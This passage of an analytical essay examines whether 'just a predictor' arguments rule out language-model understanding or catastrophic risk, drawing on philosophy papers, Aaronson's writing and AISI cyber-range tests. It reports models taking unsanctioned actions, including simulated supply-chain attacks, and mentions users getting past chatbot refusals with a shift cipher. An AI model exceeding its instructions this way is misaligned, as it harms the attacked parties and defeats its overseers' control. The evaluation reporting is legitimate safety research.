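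For the second, he appeals to experiments in which researchers built bilingual dictionaries without translated examples. A model trained on one language places its words in a pattern, with "dog" near "cat" and far from "bridge". A model trained on another language produces a similar pattern, so a program can rotate one to fit the other and find which words correspond. Søgaard concludes that the patterns reflect something outside either language. A critic can reply that matching two sets of words doesn't connect either set to actual dogs, and Søgaard accepts that his evidence supports only a weak kind of reference, to other representations of the world.

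Bender and Koller had foreseen a related difficulty. They wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. A sceptic who accepts that translation does not require understanding can keep the claim about meaning, but can no longer use it to show that a model cannot translate.

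### What "stochastic parrots" claims

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2021, and much of it concerns the social harms of building ever larger models. In a passage on understanding that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, they deny that an intention to communicate lies behind what these models write, that the models draw on a picture of the world, and that they draw on a picture of what the reader is thinking. Their reason is that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine cannot do this either. They conclude that when we find meaning in the text, we are supplying it ourselves.

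Grzankowski and colleagues call this an exclusion argument, because it concludes that a system's history rules out understanding as an explanation of what it writes. The superfluity argument discussed earlier concludes only that we do not need that explanation. A person learns to write coherently among other speakers, by working out what those speakers intend, whereas a model learns to do it by predicting words. According to the exclusion argument, only the first history produces understanding.

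Of the three denials, the one about models of the world is the easiest to test, and the evidence counts against it as a universal claim. Othello-GPT kept track of a board it had never been shown, though it was not trained on ordinary language, and Claude worked out that the animal that spins webs is a spider before saying how many legs it has. But the taxi networks' models included streets that do not exist, so such models can also be badly wrong.

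Whether models represent the reader's state of mind is more open. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write. For example, a network predicting a detective's next question does better if it tracks what the detective suspects. They find such learning especially plausible in post-training, where the reward comes from an estimate of what people prefer. Their reply shows that the sceptics have not established that models lack these representations, but a plausible account of training does not establish that models have them.

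Both sides would find their claim hard to prove. A sceptic would have to show that no part of the network carries the information. A failed search isn't enough, since the first linear probes of Othello-GPT also missed a representation of the board that was there. An enthusiast can't rely on tactful replies, since a model might have picked up tactful phrases without representing anyone's feelings. A successful probe isn't enough either, because a sufficiently flexible probe can itself learn the skill it appears to find in the model. The best evidence would be a fixed, simple method of reading the model's representation of what a user wants, together with an experiment in which changing that representation changes the reply as predicted.

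Even then, the sceptic could argue that real understanding requires a body or a particular history. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that cognitive scientists do not agree on what understanding or experience requires, so the sceptic has to defend the requirement as well as show that models do not meet it.

The parrot metaphor itself doesn't imply that the models are useless. A self-described AI skeptic defended it in *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) while telling fellow skeptics that it is wrong to say these tools can never produce useful output. The essay's main worry is that they are too useful to students who want to avoid thinking. (Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell objected to the essayist's calling them skeptics and to the original description of the metaphor as derogatory, a word the essayist then removed.)

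### Success that collapses under small changes

The robustness argument bears directly on capability. A tester rewords a problem that a model has solved, and the model now fails. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the inference in three steps:

1. If a model has a general ability, it should do well on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails one such task.
3. We should therefore become less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains the model's successes.

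The conclusion is a matter of degree, and how far our confidence should fall depends on why a capable system might have failed. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can reason about a puzzle and that it has only learned the usual answer. If a capable model would fail the reworded puzzle 10 percent of the time and a shallow one 70 percent, a single failure cuts the probability that the model is capable from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. But if the new wording happens to split words into awkward tokens, so that even a capable model would fail 60 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 46 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

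Linguists make a related distinction between competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. People who know the grammar of their language still make mistakes when they are tired. Grzankowski and colleagues mention some reasons why a language model's performance might fall short of its competence, including extra demands in the task, limits on computation and interference between its internal mechanisms.

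The most striking example is an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son needs an operation, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave that answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Some users concluded that the models only repeat what they have read. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to the way people answer a question about how many animals Moses took onto the Ark without noticing that it was Noah. The comparison is fair for a single riddle, but people see the problem at once when someone points out the change. A tester could check whether the model does too, and whether it ignores changes to puzzles that are not famous.

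In the cipher experiments, OpenAI's o1 decoded 92 percent of the messages with the most likely answers but only 47 percent of those with the least likely, although a person who knew the rule would do equally well on both. By the three steps, we should be less confident that it follows the rule as a person would. But a purely shallow explanation does not fit either, because a model that only recognised familiar sentences could not have decoded nearly half of the unlikely ones. The figures suggest that o1 used a real method but that a bias towards likely wording often led it to the wrong answer.

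Some older failures were more damaging. Bender and Koller describe a study of whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another. It had scored well by relying on the words the two sentences shared. But sentences can share every word without either implying the other, as with "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge." On examples designed to defeat this trick, BERT scored well below chance. Random guessing would have scored about at chance, so the much lower score is good evidence that BERT was consistently applying the wrong rule.

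Testers also have to decide how different a new question must be. If they change only the characters' names in a well-known puzzle, it may still be so similar to the training text that a model can pass from memory. If they change too much, they may be testing a different ability. Testers must then decide which mistakes count. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that a lack of discomfort rules out a belief.

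When the question is what a system can reliably do, competence only partly excuses its failures. Someone who needs a secret message decoded gains little from an ability that fails on half the messages. The distinction between competence and performance matters more for forecasting, because if a model has a sound method and fails for some incidental reason, its developers may be able to fix the problem quickly, for example by letting it run code on the ciphers.

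### Libraries and invented names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, through which people pass on what others have worked out. On this view, asking whether a chatbot is intelligent is a little like asking whether a library is. In 2025 she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also compared language models to markets, where prices sum up what many buyers and sellers know although the market itself knows nothing.

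Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version of this view, which they call bibliotechnism, and then raise a problem for it. Bibliotechnism adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their output must come from the people who wrote the training text. In the same way, a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the biography's author did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

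Unlike copiers, however, chatbots write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can still inherit their meaning. They imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence for others from its data, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program took its words and structure from meaningful text. Language models do something similar on a larger scale, and would produce gibberish if they were trained on it. The comparison with a library therefore allows for new sentences, which answers the most obvious objection to it.

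Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference, because nobody in the training text had called him Marion Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways people's intentions might have supplied the reference, and find a counterexample to each.

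| Whose intentions might supply the reference | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The people who rated answers in post-training | A base model, which nobody has rated, could probably do the task well enough too |
| The developers | The same model, built only to measure how probable sentences are, would write the same text |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A program that generates random prompts might produce this one by chance |
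| The reader | A frog might evolve to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, and readers could learn from it, but its croak would not be a word |

Lederman and Mahowald think the last option is the most promising for defenders of the library view but needs more work. They suggest instead that the model may have intended to refer to Robespierre. They have in mind interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Good explanations of this kind make accurate predictions in a wide range of situations and are easy to use. "She wants coffee" meets this standard, since it lets us predict that she will want less after three cups. "The apple wants to fall" does not, because we can only tell that an apple wants to fall by seeing it fall. On this view, having beliefs requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence,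 and spiders and fish may have them.

The example shows less than it may seem to. It depends on our sense that "Marion Starlight" really refers to someone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for sceptics who deny this. GPT-4 might also have written plausible facts about the French Revolution without settling on a person first. Researchers could investigate this with a tool like the one used to find the unstated "spider", by checking whether "Robespierre" is active inside a model before it describes him and whether swapping in "Danton" changes the facts it gives.

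The library view implies a limit on capability only if "transmitting what people already know" means that a model cannot work out anything new. Testers can check that by asking for answers that nobody has written down. The tiny network that learned to add on circles gave correct sums for pairs of numbers missing from its training examples, so training on examples does not restrict a network to repeating them. We can't tell from the comparison with libraries how much a particular chatbot can discover.

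### Do a chatbot's words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Lederman and Mahowald. They argue that a speaker needs certain intentions for their words to have a literal meaning, that language models cannot have these intentions, and that what the models write therefore has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her listeners naturally took her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and could belong to endlessly many possible languages,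 so something has to connect a particular use to a particular set of conventions. They think that speakers' intentions do this. These intentions need not be conscious, and a child can have them without knowing what a convention is.

Their case that models lack such intentions is weaker. They argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. This is true only of the first step, because attention soon makes the vector differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also contrast Sita, who recalls facts about New York when someone asks her for directions, with a model that only stores information about which tokens go together. The spider experiment suggests that a model can use an unstated fact to reach an answer, so the contrast is less sharp than they make it.

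Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model responds to statistical patterns and not to meaning. Suppose people spoke English*, a language with the same sentences as English but quite different meanings, and wrote exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and give the same replies. But the texts could stay the same only if nearly all the words were reinterpreted together in some contrived way. If "bat" meant "bridge" and the other words kept their meanings, people would no longer write that bats sleep in caves, and the statistics would change. Philosophers have worried that people's own words could be reinterpreted in this way too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that people's intentions rule it out, so the dispute returns to whether models can have intentions.

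These arguments don't bear on how capable language models are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the models' usefulness unquestionable, which they explain by saying that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the words. They call the result "ersatz meaning". Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, will take "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant and informative. The reader can gain knowledge this way even if the chatbot meant nothing. They acknowledge that it is unclear what justifies the reader's trust, since we usually learn from what people write by taking their word for it, and on this view the chatbot doesn't vouch for what it writes.

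## From "just a predictor" to "not dangerous"

Many people who call a chatbot "just a predictor" go on to conclude that AI poses no threat of catastrophe, such as human extinction or an attack that kills millions. The nothing-but argument stops at "S cannot do C", so they need a longer one:

1. System S is just X.
2. Nothing that is just X has C.
3. S could cause a catastrophe only if it had C.
4. Therefore S will not cause a catastrophe.

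People rarely state step 3. For the argument to work, S must also include systems that do not exist yet, because most warnings of catastrophe are about those.

Even some opponents of the "just" label accept the inference from "just a predictor" to "not dangerous". Grzankowski and colleagues write that if LLMs and forthcoming AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat, but they argue that LLMs are more than that. This concedes too much, because a machine that only writes the next token can still write commands. In what developers call an agent, ordinary software runs each command the model writes, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. If a command deletes a hospital's records, they are lost whether or not we call the model just a predictor.

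C might be understanding, goals or competence at harmful tasks, and it has to mean the same thing in steps 2 and 3.

| C | Does being "just a predictor" rule it out? | Does a catastrophe require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Disputed, with serious arguments on both sides | Doubtful, if the system can do the harmful tasks anyway |
| Goals of its own | Nobody has shown this | Plausibly for an AI takeover, but not when a person supplies the goal |
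| Competence at harmful tasks | No, since such systems have passed some tests of it | Yes, in most scenarios |

The argument seems strongest when a speaker changes what C stands for halfway through, defending step 2 with arguments about understanding and step 3 with the claim that a catastrophe would take great skill.

### Aaronson on "Justaism"

Scott Aaronson attacked this way of reasoning in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in 2024 while working part-time on AI safety at OpenAI. He called it "the religion of Justaism", whose followers hold that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot. They take this to show that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy, or perhaps a cynical distraction from the harms AI does now.

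Aaronson objects that these people treat two separate questions as one. Whether AI will surpass people at every task, or threaten their existence, is an empirical question. Whether AI will ever "truly think" is a philosophical one, and someone could consistently answer yes to either and no to the other. When a commenter on his blog argued that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, to learn and to judge moral questions, Aaronson replied that in that case it won't change civilization, it will "only seem-to-change it". His reply works for abilities we can check from outside, though it would not work for pain.

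Aaronson also complains that people move the goalposts, treating chess as the pinnacle of human thought until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and then giving Go that status. He had bet a friend $100 that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2026, and in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. He predicted that AI built on current methods would within years match the best people at any contest with objective rules and enough examples of play. This prediction leaves out much of what matters for catastrophe, because an AI would have no examples of taking over the world to learn from.

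In *Quips are what I've got*, from 2023, he had used the sceptics' premise against them. Some of them supported an open letter calling for a six-month pause in scaling, the training of ever larger models. He wrote that if LLMs are mere stochastic parrots and scaling will not change that, there is no reason to pause. Parrots could hardly plan to take over the world or help evil people plan it. Users would soon find that the models don't solve their problems, and a pause would only delay that discovery.

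Whether this is right depends on what "parrot" means. Aaronson's parrot is useless, so it is no great threat. The parrot that Bender and her co-authors described does not mean anything by its words, but it could still write code that works. Aaronson's remark therefore applies to sceptics who deny that the models can do anything and also fear that they will take over, but not to those who deny only that the models understand, as his own 2024 distinction implies.

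### Harm without understanding

In the comments on the same post, Aaronson argued that anyone who considers LLMs both rubbish and incredibly dangerous must also think that most people are "complete morons". Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people have always spent resources on things that don't work, such as rain dances and Ponzi schemes. Another mentioned the fake articles filling search results and the scammers who use AI to mimic voices, and said that neither works only on morons. That seems right, because a scammer who rings 100,000 people needs only a few of them to be tired or frightened.

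Bender, Gebru and their co-authors are the best-known sceptics who warn of serious harms. They argue that the models' lack of understanding is part of the danger, because readers treat fluent text as though somebody meant it. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as a call to attack. They also worry that extremists could produce convincing propaganda in bulk. These harms fall short of human extinction, so they don't refute step 4, but they do show that "there is nothing to fear" doesn't follow from it.

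In *I Had A Dream*, Aaronson recounts a dream about a computer science professor who called AI a sliced-up lookup table and "garbage", but also a monster that was destroying civilization. He thinks he would have gone on to agree that generative AI may be taking the world down a dangerous path, but that words like "garbage" are a bad way to talk about the danger. In the comments he wonders why critics like the professor don't join the people who want to pause AI for fear of extinction. His best guess is that those people believe AI is or may soon be truly intelligent, an idea the critics find repellent. If so, the two camps are divided by a question that neither has to settle, since the harms they fear depend on what the systems do.

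Understanding could still matter indirectly if a system without it always failed at the hard parts of a dangerous task. The sceptic would then be making a claim about competence, which testers can check.

### Whose goals?

When someone uses an AI system to attack a power grid, that person supplies the goal, and the system only needs to be good at carrying it out. The system's own goals matter more in a takeover, where it would have to keep pursuing an outcome that nobody asked for while people tried to stop it. Even this does not obviously require wanting anything in the human sense, just as a chess engine does not have to care about winning in order to win.

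Step 2 has a reasoned version for goals. In one of the futures Aaronson listed in 2024, AI becomes to us what we are to chimpanzees but never treats us as we have treated them, perhaps because systems trained in the current way don't tend to do such things. That explanation is about what training produces, so evidence can count for or against it.

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own routine cyber tests. These cases undermine the reassurance that a predictor will only do what someone tells it to. They do not establish that a model has lasting aims of its own, since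 it may go beyond its instructions merely because a forbidden route looks like the quickest way to finish a task.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The most direct measurements of competence at a harmful task come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a range called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

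AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The models received the goal of gaining control of the company's research systems and no help after that.

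| Model | Range | Complete attacks | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours and $168 |

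The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

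These results refute step 2 for this kind of competence. The phrase "next-token predictor" fits GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra equally well, but one failed every time and the other always succeeded.

AISI gave important caveats, though. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public using these models would not get the same help. The range had automatic protection but no human or AI security team watching for intruders and responding to them. Some standard Windows protections were off, and the imaginary company, unlike most real ones, used no cloud services. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. In effect, the models started out already inside the network.

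AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might all improve the results. But the floor applies only to this range, and the models could achieve less against a company with a good security team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that nobody should take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also expects models of similar ability with downloadable weights to appear during 2027, and users can strip the safeguards from those.

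Results on real software and hardware are less lopsided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

The trend is harder to interpret than any single result. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In December AISI wrote that it had no evidence of a coming slowdown, which is a weaker claim than a forecast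 that progress will continue.

Engadget reports that a hack using AI took down some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, for days. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK department. "AI-assisted" can cover anything from drafting a fake email to running the whole operation, and criminals took down government services long before they had language models. The Department for Work and Pensions hack is therefore weak evidence about what these systems can do alone, though it is good evidence that attackers find them useful.

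Breaking into a company is not a catastrophe either. An attacker who wanted to cause one would need to do much more after getting in, and cyber tests don't measure skills such as making a biological weapon.

### What the mechanism is evidence for

A careful sceptic can accept every number above, drop the claim that predictors *cannot* cause a catastrophe, and argue instead that how a system works and how it learned are evidence of how far its abilities will generalise. Models do worse where examples are rare, as the cipher tests showed, and the taxi networks navigated badly when streets closed. Causing a catastrophe would be a very unfamiliar task, with no successful examples in the training text, many steps and opponents who adapt. The mechanism therefore gives us some reason to think a catastrophe is less likely.

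To use invented numbers, suppose a sceptic thinks that AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its abilities generalised to the relevant situations, and no chance otherwise. If studying the mechanism leads the sceptic to lower the probability of generalisation from 50 to 20 percent, the estimated risk falls from 10 to 4 percent. That is a large reduction, but a 4 percent chance of catastrophe is still enormous.

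Zero Energy pushes the estimate back up somewhat, because the models had to find their own way through a network with no planted route. The size of the increase should depend on how unfamiliar the network was. It was new as a whole, but its parts were standard business software, and there is a great deal of text online about such software.

Poor generalisation can also make a system more dangerous. Joshua Zelinsky, a commenter on *I Had A Dream*, recalls that users got round some early chatbots' safeguards by writing forbidden requests in a shift cipher. A person who found a request repugnant would still refuse it in code. Zelinsky takes the chatbots' failure to do so as a sign that LLMs lack some of the ways people form goals. If so, that is a reason both to doubt that they think as we do and to worry about them, since their training in what to refuse had generalised less well than their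 ability to read the cipher.

Another commenter, John Schilling, argues that an LLM's mechanism limits its ability. He writes that a table made by slicing up and recombining the internet can never be smarter than the internet, so an LLM supplies "mediocrity, fast and cheap". Another reader replied with the earlier example of predicting the factors of a product. But even if Schilling's conclusion were true, it would be only mildly reassuring. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a thousand attacks like those on Zero Energy would total $168,000, and an attacker who can make that many attempts doesn't need to be brilliant.

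Aaronson's 2024 list of possible futures included one in which progress fizzles, as it did before earlier "AI winters". LLMs would still change the economy, perhaps as much as the internet did, but nobody would turn them into stable agents that pursue goals in the real world. That was a reasonable possibility to list in 2024, but a sceptic who favours it now has to explain why agents that can work unaided for 15 hours in a simulated network will stay confined to simulations.

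### Inferring danger from a world model

Evidence that a network has a world model does not show that it is dangerous. Enthusiasts and alarmed observers sometimes infer that it does, which is the reverse of the sceptic's mistake. Othello-GPT has an internal model of the board, but all it can do with it is name a square. Weather-forecasting software represents the atmosphere in great detail without being dangerous. Answering "it's just a predictor" with "good prediction requires a model of the world" may correct a mistake about the machine, but it does not by itself give anyone a reason to fear it.

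Aaronson came close to this inference in 2023. When a reader accused him of believing that LLMs were both a "galactic leap" and benign, he replied, half joking, that they were one or the other but not both, which implies that a great enough leap could not be benign. In a talk the following year he allowed for both, since one of the futures he described had AI far surpassing us without turning on us.

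Whether a system could cause a catastrophe depends on which harmful tasks it can do, what its software gives it access to, who directs it, and how well other people can detect and stop it. A world model may help it do harmful tasks. But the same network, with the same world model, is far more dangerous with a command line and its safeguards off than when it can only answer questions about recipes.
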